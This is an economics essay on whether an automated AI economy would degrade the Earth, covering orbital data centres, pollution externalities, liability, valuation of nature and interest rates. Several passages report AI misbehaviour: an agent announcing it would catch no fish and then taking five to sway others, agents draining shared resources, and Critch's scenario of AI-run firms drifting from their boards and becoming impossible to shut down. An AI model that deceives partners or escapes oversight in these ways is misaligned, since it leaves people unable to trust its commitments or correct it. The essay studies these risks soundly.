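If machines did their computing in orbit, their heat would radiate into space and they would need no farmland. SpaceX has asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch a million data-centre satellites. It plans to launch the first of its Starmind AI satellites in late 2027, according to Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* (2026).

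Orbital data centres are still too expensive to compete with those on the ground. Launching a kilogram into orbit costs about $1,500. Parrack and Moorhouse expect orbital and ground data centres to cost about the same once launches fall to around $100 a kilogram, which SpaceX's Starship might reach if each rocket flew about ten times. They doubt that a meaningful share of the world's computing will be in orbit before 2030.

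The NASA physicist Slava Turyshev is more pessimistic. In *Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) calculates that each kilowatt of computing needs 34 to 59 kilograms of spacecraft, including solar panels and the radiators that shed its heat. In *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?*, Tomaswick (2026) reports a later analysis by Turyshev in which orbital data centres cost 19 to 29 percent more than those on the ground, even if launch costs $100 a kilogram. They break even only when electricity on the ground costs about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times what industrial data centres pay in Texas. Both sets of estimates depend on hardware that nobody has yet flown at scale, so it isn't surprising that they differ.

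For the Earth's heat, the amount of computing in orbit matters more than its price. In Parrack and Moorhouse's fastest scenario, 100 gigawatts of computing is in orbit by the end of 2030, equal to half a percent of the energy people use today. To use a hundred times today's energy in orbit instead of on Earth, machines would need about 80 billion tonnes of satellites, at 40 kilograms per kilowatt. If each satellite lasted five years, machines would have to launch 16 billion tonnes a year to replace them. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* reports that Elon Musk's stated goal is 1 to 10 million tonnes a year.

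The launches would add some heat, but not enough to cancel the benefit. By a rough calculation, the fuel Starship burns would release about 8 percent as much energy as its cargo of satellites would use in five years.

Pollution is a bigger worry. Old satellites burn up on re-entry and leave aluminium oxide in the upper atmosphere. The US weather and ocean agency simulated 10,000 tonnes of satellites re-entering each year and found changes in the upper atmosphere, including a weaker ozone hole in spring. Musk's goal is at least a hundred times that amount, and nobody knows what effect it would have. Rocket exhaust now affects ozone by less than 0.1 percent, according to *Space Sustainability* (2026), but some studies expect a significant effect by 2050.

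Whether moving data centres to orbit would reduce carbon emissions depends mostly on what they replace. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) estimates that launching a two-kilowatt computer would emit 330 to 630 kilograms of carbon dioxide, while running it on gas power on the ground would emit about 8,000 kilograms a year. But it assumes only 5 kilograms of spacecraft per kilowatt, about a seventh of Turyshev's lowest figure. Even if launch emissions were seven times higher, they would still be less than a year's emissions from gas power. Parrack and Moorhouse also find that orbital data centres would emit less than gas-powered ones, but they think a data centre on the ground running entirely on renewable power would be cleaner still. Researchers at Saarland University found that orbital data centres could have a larger carbon footprint than those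 on the ground once manufacturing, launch and disposal are included, according to Futurism's *Crunching Numbers in Space*.

Launching a data centre into orbit also gives a company little reason to close a working one on Earth. Fast Company Middle East's *The environmental cost of putting data centers in space* reports that Musk has called orbit "obviously the only way to scale", which is an argument for adding computing, not for moving what already exists. If land or electricity on Earth became scarce, companies would put some new capacity in orbit but keep using the land and electricity they had. Orbital data centres would reduce the strain on the Earth only if something else, such as a legal cap on heat, limited growth on the ground.

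Computing is also a small part of the problem. In the fastest-growing economy that *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes, data centres make up about 0.5 percent of output, while construction and machinery make up more than a third. Moving heavy industry off the Earth would require mines and factories on the Moon or asteroids, and factories on Earth would have to build the first ones. An economy that doubled every year or two could do a great deal of damage to the Earth before its industry could move elsewhere.

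## Would agents that do not need ecosystems count the damage?

Growth on this scale would harm people mostly as a by-product, so a machine economy would limit the harm only if whoever ran its mines, factories and power stations had a reason to. Economists say an agent internalizes an external cost when it takes the harm to others into account in its decisions, because of a price, a rule, liability or concern for the victims. An agent that depends on the damaged ecosystem also suffers part of the harm itself. Automation would weaken this reason for restraint, but it may already be weak for most polluters.

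### How far does self-interest limit pollution?

Suppose the operator of a lakeside factory can save money by dumping barrels of waste in the lake instead of treating them. The first barrel saves almost $100 a day, each further barrel saves a dollar less, and the hundredth saves nothing. If the operator dumps q barrels a day, one more barrel saves 100 − q dollars. Each barrel dumped does $60 of damage to the people and businesses that use the lake.

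An operator who cares only about money keeps dumping until the saving from one more barrel equals the operator's own share of the damage. If that share is s, dumping stops where 100 − q = 60s, or

q = 100 − 60s

If the lake's only user is the operator, s is 1 and the operator stops dumping at 40 barrels, because each further barrel would do more damage than it saves. An operator who is one of a thousand equal users loses 6 cents per barrel and stops at 99.94. An operator who doesn't use the lake at all stops at 100.

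| Share of the damage the operator bears | Barrels dumped a day | Savings minus damage, for everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | $800 |
| Half | 70 | $350 |
| A quarter | 85 | −$213 |
| A thousandth | 99.94 | −$996 |
| None | 100 | −$1,000 |

When a small competitor stops needing the lake, it dumps only an extra 0.06 of a barrel a day, because it was already ignoring nearly all the damage. For the same reason, eight billion people who all need a stable climate are changing it anyway, and few Indian farmers buried their dead cattle after the vultures disappeared.

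A dominant agent is different. When the lake's only user hands the factory to machines that have no use for the lake, dumping rises from 40 barrels to 100. Dominant agents may become more common, because AI could make companies much larger. Hadfield and Koh suggest that companies stay limited in size partly because people communicate slowly and dislike work. AI agents can share information almost instantly, and developers can design them not to shirk. In one model Hadfield and Koh cite, an economy of many specialized firms suddenly becomes one of a few giants spread across many industries as coordination gets easier. Those giants would look after the planet better than thousands of small firms do if they needed it alive, but otherwise they would not have that reason to protect it.

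Machines would probably have some use for the lake, such as for cooling water. If each barrel cost them $3 in clogged pipes, a sole machine operator would stop at 97 barrels, and people would bear the other $57 of damage from each barrel.

Dependence also affects who will support common limits. Suppose that a thousand identical factories surround the lake, and their operators are its thousand users. If one operator dumps an extra barrel, the damage to the lake costs that operator 6 cents. If a rule allows all thousand to dump an extra barrel, the damage costs each operator $60, so all of them would vote for a limit of 40 barrels per factory, even though each would be tempted to break it. An operator who didn't use the lake would vote against the limit because it would cost $1,800 a day in lost savings. Once 501 operators no longer needed the lake, the limit would lose the vote.

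Similar votes have happened many times. Members of the British Parliament breathed the same smog that killed thousands of Londoners in December 1952, and in 1956 they passed the Clean Air Act. Londoners had kept burning coal even though they needed clean air, because one household's fire made almost no difference to the air it breathed. But their shared need for clean air helped win support for the law.

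### Could people pay machines to stop?

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that a polluter and its victims can sometimes solve the problem by bargaining. If the factory is dumping 100 barrels, cutting back to 40 costs its operator $1,800 a day and saves the lake's users $3,600, so any payment from the users between those amounts leaves both sides better off. If the users have a legal right to a clean lake, the operator can instead buy their permission to dump 40 barrels. Either way, the factory ends up dumping 40, as long as bargaining costs nothing and everyone agrees on who holds which rights. Coase knew that these conditions seldom hold, and they would be even less likely to hold for a machine economy that damaged the whole Earth.

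The atmosphere has some eight billion users, and each of them would do best if the others paid to keep it clean. AI could make bargaining on this scale easier, since everyone could have an agent to negotiate for them. Hadfield and Koh also point out that agents might be able to read each other's source code. In theory, this lets two agents cooperate even in a single encounter where each would normally gain by cheating, because each can commit to cooperating only if the other has made the same commitment. But a person whose agent refused to pay for clean air would still breathe it if others paid. Hadfield and Koh warn that people might choose agents that care little about reaching a deal, since such agents bargain harder. If everyone did this, many worthwhile deals would fall through.

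A bargain also requires both sides to keep their promises. In a fishing game described in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), the AI agent Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would catch nothing, then took five fish. Its stated reason for the announcement was to influence the other agents. In another round, the same model announced two fish and took none because the others might take too many. Broken promises aren't always greedy, but they make it harder to pay somebody for restraint.

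Unequal wealth is a bigger obstacle. The lake's users would gain $3,600 a day from the cut to 40 barrels, but they can offer only the money they have. If they can spare only $500 a day between them, they can buy a reduction to about 68 barrels at most. With $50, they can get it down to 90. A given amount of pollution harms their health equally in both cases. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence without any sudden takeover, argues that the economy serves consumers because they have money, and that they have money mainly because they can do useful work. If machines did that work, most people would have less to offer a polluter while there was more pollution to stop.

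Finally, nobody has settled who owns the atmosphere. If machine companies had the right to pollute it, people would have to pay them every year not to, and other companies could threaten to pollute to get paid too. If people had the right to clean air, somebody would have to enforce it against the machines. People not yet born can't take part in this bargaining.

### Could people sue?

Liability avoids the need for a bargain. If a court makes the factory's operator pay $60 for every barrel, the operator stops at 40. But a court can't collect more than the operator owns, so an operator that can't pay for the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

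Suppose the operator is an AI agent that passes on its savings as it makes them and keeps $600 in its own account. If it dumps 40 barrels, it saves $3,200 and owes $2,400, so an operator who had to pay in full would come out $800 ahead. If it dumps all 100 barrels, it saves $5,000 and owes $6,000, but the court can take only $600, so the agent comes out $4,400 ahead. In this example, liability deters the agent from dumping everything only if the court can seize more than $4,200.

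Companies run by people already leave others to pay for their damage. American oil and gas companies have gone bankrupt or disappeared, leaving more than 100,000 known unplugged wells, and taxpayers now pay for much of the work of plugging them. AI agents might do this more often, because an agent is cheap to create and needs few assets of its own. An owner could set up a new agent for each polluting job and delete it afterwards.

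Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to make agents accountable. Governments could require every agent to be registered to a person or company that answers for whatever the agent does. But courts rarely hold people liable for actions they couldn't foresee or prevent, and an instruction as general as "go make $1 million" makes the agent's actions hard to foresee. Alternatively, governments could treat agents as legal persons, as they do corporations. The agents would then need assets in their own names that a court could seize. Lawmakers could also require insurance, as they do for cars, but someone would have to enforce that requirement.

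None of these measures would make liability work for the worst outcomes. The damage from making the Earth uninhabitable would exceed the assets of any company, and few people would survive to sue.

### Companies that no longer need people

People need money to pay polluters to stop, and working courts to sue them. The production web story in Andrew Critch's 2021 *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes how people could gradually lose the use of both without anyone intending it.

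The story begins with software that helps managers run their companies. It works so well that managers let it do nearly all of their work, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. Automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities start to trade mostly with each other because they can make deals faster that way. They replace their remaining workers with robots and give them generous retirement packages.

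People benefit for a while. The companies sell them many kinds of goods very cheaply, which makes it almost impossible to argue in court that the companies are harming consumers. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and even the companies' own boards can't tell whether they are serving people or merely keeping them quiet. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies are too well defended and too closely tied to people's basic needs for anyone to shut them down or stop them using up people's land and water.

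Critch tells three versions of the story. In one, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks and some governments do keep up, but countries with looser rules attract more of the companies and grow faster, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. All three versions end the same way because competition to produce more drives them. Critch concludes that fixing one company's AI might not be enough, and that people may also need to reduce the competitive pressure.

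In their survey, Critch and Krueger call the underlying danger economic displacement. If a group of corporations could maintain and expand an economy without any people, humanity would lose its "trade leverage", since the corporations would want nothing that people could offer or withhold. Most people could not bargain for the survival of their species. They would be safe only if the leading corporations agreed to provide, or at least allow, something like social assistance and environmental protection, for reasons unrelated to what people produce.

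Under full automation, people seem very likely to lose the leverage they get from work. But pensioners and landowners have economic power today without working, though only because governments and courts uphold their claims.

Several readers objected to the production web story in the comments under the post. One asked why the shareholders would end up without food or water if each company's AI served them. Competition might force companies to invest heavily, but it doesn't determine who receives the proceeds. A loyal AI could expand as fast as its rivals and still use the profits as its owners wished. If food became severely scarce, it would work as hard on producing food as other companies worked on new factories. On this view, the companies in the story fail because their AI is disloyal, and the remedy is to make AI that does what its owners want. Another reader added that loyal AI advisers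 would warn the American and Chinese governments, which are powerful enough to regulate companies and whose leaders don't want to die either.

Critch answered that loyalty is a matter of degree. An automated chief executive that meets its board regularly will stay close to what the directors want, but the meetings slow the company down. Directors who fear faster rivals tell it to go ahead without them, and it obeys. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to agree. Critch estimated at least a 10 percent chance that such a race between two or more cultures would end in human extinction. The critics replied that an AI which keeps its directors happy while drifting away from what they want is a textbook case of disloyalty.

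The critics are right that the story depends on serious disloyalty, since it's hard to see why a loyal company would let its own shareholders starve. But their objection doesn't apply to ordinary pollution because, as another reader pointed out, a company can raise its share price by poisoning the place where its shareholders live. A perfectly loyal AI working for one of the lake's thousand users would dump 99.94 barrels, because that is most profitable for its owner. It would also advise its owner to vote for a limit of 40 barrels for everyone. Loyal AI would help mainly by making common limits easier to agree on, and it would do little for people who owned no companies and had no vote.

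### When machines copy themselves

Economists have a standard reason to expect competition to serve people. Under certain conditions, including full information and no externalities, market prices lead even selfish firms to an efficient outcome, one in which nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Pollution breaks this result because the polluter doesn't pay for the damage. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) uses a "mutant" model to show that self-copying machines can break it even without pollution.

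Each machine's software contains a number, h, that sets how many copies of itself the machine makes before it starts making goods for people. A normal machine has an h of 1, so it only replaces itself, while a mutant has a higher h. People own all the firms and the electricity supply, and decide how much electricity each machine gets.

If buyers can see h, the price of mutants falls, firms give them less electricity, and they die out. If buyers can't see h, every machine gets the same electricity, so the mutants multiply fastest and take over.

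In the case in between, buyers can measure how many copies each machine made, but not quite exactly. Suppose that measurements can be off by up to 0.1 copies, with larger errors steadily rarer, and that buyers scrap all the copies whenever a reading is too high for a normal machine. A machine that makes 1.02 copies is caught 2 percent of the time. On average it leaves just under one surviving copy, so its line slowly dies out. A machine that makes 1.01 copies is caught 0.5 percent of the time and leaves about 1.005 surviving copies, so its line spreads. More accurate measurement doesn't solve the problem, because machines with a smaller deviation can still spread. This is the core of the proof that any imperfection in measurement, however small, ends with people consuming nothing.

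The proof depends on the assumption that the largest errors are extremely rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would have a 5 percent chance of catching the machine that makes 1.01 copies, and its line would die out. The model also assumes that each machine loads its own software, including any mistakes, onto its copies. A real manufacturer could instead install the software from a verified original and check that the two match exactly. That wouldn't work for AI systems that train or design their successors, because each successor is meant to be different from the last.

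The model is therefore better as a warning about one kind of AI than as a forecast for the economy. It does show that legal ownership might not be enough to keep an economy working for people, because the people in it own everything and can unplug any machine but can't tell which ones to unplug.

### How AI agents treat a shared resource

Researchers have begun to test how AI agents behave when they share a resource they can use up. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced the best-known test, GovSim. Five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they decide in private how much to catch, then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-tonne limit. If the lake starts full, the agents can catch a total of 50 tonnes a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, the fishery collapses. In other versions, the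 agents graze sheep on a common pasture or run factories that pollute a river.

Most of the 15 models tested never sustained the resource for the full 12 months. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53 percent of runs. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21 percent, and they did better still when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. When an agent that pursued only its own profit joined a group of GPT-4o agents, the group's success rate fell to 33 percent.

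Those models are now very old, and better reasoning hasn't simply fixed the problem. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues gave seven agents 20 tokens each per round to keep or put into a common fund that benefited everyone. Ordinary models contributed about 14 to 19 tokens on average, while models trained to reason at length, such as o1 and o3-mini, contributed about 5 to 13. People in a similar experiment gave about 18. The fund couldn't run out, so the experiment tested generosity more than conservation.

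Group size matters too. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models write complete strategies as computer programs, some for users who wanted to help the group and some for selfish users. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever was earning more. Groups of four sharing a resource ended up with 91 percent of the greatest possible benefit, while groups of 64 ended up with 15 percent, and most users in that case had switched to selfish strategies. Willis and colleagues think small groups did better partly because some consisted entirely of cooperative users, whom others copied because they earned a lot. The lake example suggests a further reason. Someone who takes too much bears about a quarter of the loss in a group of four, but less than 2 percent in a group of 64.

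A July 2026 experiment comes closest to a machine economy, because the agents need the resource to keep themselves running. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues told four agents to protect their own electricity supply. The agents couldn't talk to each other, but each could store power, reduce its own use, add to a shared reserve or draw from it. The reserve grew back more slowly once the agents had drawn it down too far.

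The agents preserved the reserve as long as their demand was no greater than its fastest rate of regrowth. When demand was 20 percent higher, they emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs and then ran short of power. They could have avoided this by using slightly less. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even four entirely selfish agents would have preserved the reserve if they had given enough weight to later rounds. Telling the models to reason harder helped Gemini a great deal but made no clear difference to GPT or Grok. Like people, these agents did not reliably conserve a resource just because they needed it.

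Agents that can make rules do better, at least when there is enough food for everyone. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let GovSim agents write laws as short programs and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs in which the community survived without anyone starving rose from 52.5 to 75 percent, although the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, the share rose only from 0 to 2.5 percent. A stockpile of 100 fish that the agents could vote to share raised it to 27.5 percent.

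Rehm also found that agents were much more willing to harm someone the ballot didn't name. They passed an expulsion law 8 percent of the time when the ballot showed which member would have to leave, but 55 percent of the time when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. Pollution is more like the second ballot, since its victims are usually unnamed and the harm often comes later.

In all these experiments, the agents wanted or needed the shared resource. None tested agents that could profit from destroying something only people needed, which is the most important case for this question. Most of the 2026 experiments also used small, cheap models, and the results varied a lot with the instructions and the rules of the game. The experiments are therefore better evidence that restraint is fragile than of how any future AI would behave.

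### What the current AI boom does to the environment

People still decide whether to build data centres, and those people need a habitable planet. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5 percent of the world's total, and the International Energy Agency expected that to more than double by 2030. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), a report for the German Informatics Society, cites a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that data centres' demand for power will grow from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 in 2030. AI would account for about 70 percent of that demand.

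Climate targets have not kept Microsoft's and Google's emissions down. In 2020 Microsoft promised to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030, and in 2021 Google set a goal of net-zero emissions by the same year. Schön and colleagues report that Google's emissions were 51 percent higher in 2024 than in 2019, even though it bought more renewable energy and made its computing more efficient. Microsoft reported a 29 percent rise since 2020, largely because of new AI infrastructure.

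The companies may still be doing more good than harm, even though their emissions are rising. Hundreds of millions of people want to use AI, and in the lake example the best outcome for everyone was 40 barrels, not zero. But the figures do show that a voluntary target is weak when it conflicts with growth.

Data centres' water use is easy to underestimate because most of it happens at the power stations that supply them. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed about 17 billion gallons of water directly in 2023, mostly for cooling, while those power stations consumed about 211 billion. A company can therefore reduce the water use it reports by switching to a cooling system that needs more electricity, even if total water use rises.

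Gas turbines in Memphis are a clearer case of a company leaving others to live with its pollution. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI began running turbines beside its Colossus data centre because the local grid couldn't supply enough power in time, and waiting for cleaner power would have meant losing time to its rivals. It had no air permits for the turbines, and the company and some local officials held that temporary ones didn't need any. In spring 2025, environmental lawyers counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs. Such turbines give off nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and nearby residents, whose air was already badly polluted, had to breathe the exhaust. That July, the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines.

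The American government has meanwhile made it easier to build without first assessing the environmental damage. Since 1970, federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that an agency approving a railway for crude oil didn't have to study the extra drilling and refining the railway would lead to. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to look for exemptions that would let large data centres and their power supplies skip a full review. Supporters of such changes point out that reviews can take years and also delay solar farms and power lines. The European Union, by contrast, now requires all but the smallest data centres to report their energy and water use, though this rule doesn't limit how much they use.

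Schön and colleagues think the larger risks come from AI's effects on other industries. For example, if AI makes a product cheaper to produce, people may buy so much more of it that total pollution rises. Their report draws on published research and six interviews, so it illustrates these risks without measuring them. But the concern is reasonable, because data centres still cause only a small part of the world's emissions.

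### What human-run companies can show about machines

These companies' conduct supports the main result of the lake example. Their executives, engineers and shareholders all need a stable climate, yet emissions have risen because each company bears only a tiny share of the harm it does. Replacing those people with machines that don't need one would probably make little difference to how much any one company pollutes for profit.

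Not needing ecosystems could make much more difference to the other restraints on a company. Google and Microsoft set climate targets partly because their staff, customers and investors wanted them to. In Memphis, residents complained, lawyers flew over the site, and a county agency had the power to refuse a permit. All of these people breathe the air they were trying to protect. An autonomous machine economy would have no human staff or customers, so it may behave worse than we would expect from the record of today's companies.

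AI systems might also behave better than companies do. Developers could train an AI, unlike a board of directors, to obey pollution limits even when nobody was checking. An AI might also care about people or wildlife for its own reasons. The conduct of today's companies doesn't rule this out, because their AI systems have not yet been in charge of deciding how much to pollute.

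## Would human owners pay to keep the Earth habitable?

In a human-owned automated economy, all profits would still go to people, who need a habitable Earth to survive. These owners would be far richer than most people are today. The hope is that they would spend some of their money on keeping the Earth habitable, just as some rich people already pay to protect nature. In 2018, for example, Chile created new national parks partly from about a million acres that an American couple, Douglas and Kristine Tompkins, had bought with fortunes made in clothing.

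### How nature's value changes as people get richer

Robots can make more houses and phones, but they can't easily make more coastline. As produced goods become plentiful, people will give up more of them for a scarce ecosystem service. Economists call this the relative price effect.

Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2024), in *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay*, made the largest attempt so far to measure it. They gathered surveys that asked people what they would pay to protect or improve something in nature, such as a forest or the local air, and kept those that also reported income. This gave them 735 estimates from 396 studies in 74 countries. They found an income elasticity of about 0.6, which means that people with 10 percent more income would pay about 6 percent more. The rise in nature's relative value each year is then

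price growth = 0.6 × (growth of goods − growth of ecosystem services)

From 1993 to 2016, world income per person grew by about 1.8 percent a year, while ecosystem services shrank by about 1 percent a year, according to a rough average of forest area, wildlife populations, extinction risk, air quality and climate. As a result, the value of ecosystem services rose by about 1.7 percent a year relative to goods. Drupp and colleagues calculate that the World Bank should increase its estimate of the non-timber value of forests by about 40 percent to account for this rise over time.

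Suppose automation makes goods grow by 20 percent a year while ecosystem services shrink by 0.5 percent. The gap is 20.5 points, and nature's relative value rises by about 12 percent a year. After 20 years, people would give up more than nine times as many goods for the same stretch of forest.

But they would also have 38 times as many goods. If a household valued nature at $20 for every $100 of goods it consumed, it would value nature at only about $4.50 per $100 after 20 years. An income elasticity of 0.6 implies that the elasticity of substitution between goods and nature, σ, is about 1.7 (1 ÷ 0.6) in people's welfare, as distinct from production. Because σ is above 1, nature's share of what people would spend falls as goods become plentiful, even though its price rises.

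How much the falling share matters depends on what it costs to protect nature. If a factory can clean up its waste with filters and robots, the cost in goods should stay about the same or fall, and people could easily afford it as they get richer. But if protecting nature means leaving land empty, the cost is whatever machines could have produced there, which might grow as fast as the economy. Suppose people value a forest at ten times what its land is worth to industry. If its value to people rises by 12 percent a year and its value to industry by 20 percent, industry could outbid people after about 33 years.

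Very rich people might behave differently. Drupp and colleagues found an elasticity of 1.91 in the highest-income quarter of their data, which implies a σ of about 0.5. Nature's relative value would then rise by 39 percent a year in the same example, and its share of spending would grow. However, that estimate's uncertainty range is about 0.9 to 3, and the estimate for the richer half of the data is only 0.71. The owners of an automated economy could be richer than almost anyone in these surveys, so nobody knows which figure would apply to them.

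The surveys also asked about small changes. On average, people said they would pay $164 a year for things like a cleaner river or a protected wood, but they didn't actually have to pay. Only three of the 735 estimates concerned pollination. Drupp and colleagues acknowledge assuming that answers about mostly small projects also hold for the whole planet, but we can infer little about what people would pay to be able to go outside at all from what they would pay for a better local park.

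### The minimum people need

Nobody would trade their last breathable air for more phones. *Subsistence, Substitutability and Sustainability in Consumption* (Baumgärtner, Drupp and Quaas, 2017) therefore adds a subsistence level of environmental services to the usual formula for welfare. Below this level, a person gives reaching it absolute priority over having more goods. Above it, substitution gets easier the more environmental services the person has, but the elasticity of substitution approaches the usual σ only when those services are very plentiful.

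Drupp and colleagues show how this changes the price formula:

price growth = 0.6 × [growth of goods − growth of services × E/(E − M)]

- E is the present level of ecosystem services.
- M is the minimum that people need.

Suppose goods grow by 20 percent a year and services shrink by 0.5 percent. If services (E) are twice the minimum (M), the minimum hardly matters: nature's relative value rises by 12.6 percent a year, compared with 12.3 percent without a minimum. If E is only 1 percent above M, it rises by 42 percent a year.

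This is partly reassuring, because people close to the minimum would pay almost anything to stop the decline, but the warning comes very late. At a decline of 0.5 percent a year, people whose services are 1 percent above the minimum would reach it in two years. If the threat is heat, the oceans may by then have absorbed enough to make further warming hard to avoid. Owners who looked ahead would act earlier. Drupp and colleagues also point out that prices wouldn't rise much faster than usual if people managed ecosystems well enough to stay far from the minimum.

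At ordinary growth rates, the effect of the minimum builds slowly. In a separate paper, Drupp estimated that governments should discount future ecosystem services at a rate more than a percentage point lower than for manufactured goods. The difference grows by only half a point over 300 years.

A person can also get the minimum indoors. A machine in a sealed building can supply breathable air, for example, so someone who can afford such a building may be far above the minimum while everyone else on the planet is below it.

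### Why an owner might use up a living resource

Even someone who owns a valuable natural resource outright may choose to destroy it. People often blame the near-extinction of whales on open access to the sea, where one crew may kill any whale that another spares. *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (Clark, 1973) showed that a sole owner might also hunt a species to extinction.

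Suppose one company owns all 75,000 whales of a species. Each whale is worth $10,000, and the company can kill 2,000 a year without reducing the population. Sustainable hunting brings in $20 million a year. Killing every whale at once brings in $750 million, which would earn $37.5 million a year at 5 percent interest. An owner who cares only about money would kill them all, because the whale population grows more slowly than money invested at that rate.

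Perrings and Kinzig (2018), in *Biological Conservation and Economic Theory*, trace the general rule to the economist Harold Hotelling's 1931 work on mining. An owner can sell a resource and earn interest on the proceeds, or keep it for another year. A resource that is kept can gain value because it grows and because its price rises. If it also provides services while it is alive, such as a forest that attracts paying visitors, the owner gains from those too. An owner who wants the most money therefore keeps the resource only if

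natural growth + price growth + yearly services ≥ interest rate

where yearly services are a percentage of the resource's present value.

Clark's whales fail this test partly because, as Perrings and Kinzig explain, he assumed that their price wouldn't rise enough to make up for slow breeding. Under that assumption, only the rising cost of finding the last whales could save them.

Economists have disagreed ever since about how often an owner would choose extinction. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction. Comment on Smith*, showed that Smith's similar result depended on special assumptions about harvesting, without which even a very slow-growing species should survive. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, found that when the benefits don't rise in proportion to the harvest, extinction is the best choice only if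 the population is already small. Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010), in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, defended the old fear that private ownership could lead to extinction. A reply, *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources: Comment*, argued that nobody should presume this outcome, because the most profitable fish population may be large even with slow growth and a much higher interest rate.

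The critics seem to have the stronger case about fish, because boats must burn more and more fuel to find the last few. But the last hectare of forest is no harder to find than the first, and it may be cheaper to clear because the roads and machines are already there.

### Interest rates in a fast-growing economy

Whether an owner keeps a forest depends heavily on the interest rate, and AI could raise it a great deal. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

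r = ρ + θg

- r is the interest rate after inflation.
- ρ is impatience, the extra weight people give to consumption now just because it comes sooner.
- g is the growth of consumption per person.
- θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more interest. With the values Chow and colleagues use for a rough calculation, the interest rate equals the growth rate plus 1 percentage point. Growth of 1 percent a year gives an interest rate of 2 percent, growth of 20 percent gives 21 percent, and growth of 30 percent, their benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31 percent.

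If an owner sold a forest for $1 million today and invested the proceeds at 21 percent interest, they would earn $210,000 in a year. If they kept the forest, 2 percent tree growth would add $20,000, and a 12 percent price rise, as in the earlier example, would add $120,000. To match the interest, the forest's services would have to provide the remaining $70,000, or 7 percent of the forest's value, every year.

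The table repeats this calculation for other growth rates. In every row the trees grow by 2 percent a year, and ecosystem services as a whole shrink by 0.5 percent.

| Growth of goods | Interest rate | Price growth | Yearly services needed to save the forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 1.5% | None |
| 10% | 11% | 6.3% | 2.7% of its value |
| 20% | 21% | 12.3% | 6.7% |
| 30% | 31% | 18.3% | 10.7% |

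Faster growth makes nature more valuable, but in these examples it raises the return on machines even more. At 2 percent growth, the owner would keep the forest even if it provided no services.

A forest may well provide services worth 7 percent of its value, such as storing carbon, holding back floods and cooling the air, but most of these benefits go to people who don't pay the owner. If the services are worth 10 percent and the owner can collect only 1 percent, the owner clears a forest that was worth keeping. The owner also gains from the rising price only if somebody will eventually pay it, and survey respondents may value forests more each year without offering to buy one.

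The result is sensitive to θ. Chow and colleagues report that economists usually choose values equivalent to a θ between 0.5 and 5. With θ at 0.5, growth of 20 percent gives an interest rate of only 11 percent, and the owner keeps the forest for its growth and rising price alone. With θ at 2, the interest rate is 41 percent, and the owner keeps the forest only if its annual services are worth at least about 27 percent of its value. A higher income elasticity could make the forest worth keeping without those services. At the 1.91 that Drupp and colleagues found for the highest incomes, its price would rise by 39 percent a year.

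Growth might also fail to raise interest rates. Chow and colleagues note that people could stay eager to save if new products kept giving them more to want, or if they cared mainly about keeping up with their neighbours. But a higher risk of extinction would raise rates even without growth, because people don't save for a future they don't expect to see. Owners who began to fear that the Earth would become uninhabitable could therefore have less financial reason to preserve it.

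So far the bond market doesn't show the predicted rise in yields. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bonds around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases that forecasters took as a sign of faster progress.

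In the simplest model, this would mean investors came to expect slower growth in consumption or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity. But Andrews and Farboodi also consider the possibility that AI's gains go to wealthy people who save much of their income, which would push yields down even if growth sped up. Ordinary workers could also push yields down. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates, investment, productivity, prices, and more* points out that people who worry about their jobs may save more.

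*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion in a model where people's wealth determines how much AI labour they will later control. Even before any breakthrough happens, the race to build up wealth raises one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without the race. If rates instead stayed low because the rich were saving most of the gains, more forests might pass the owner's test, but fewer people would own them.

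### Who would have the money?

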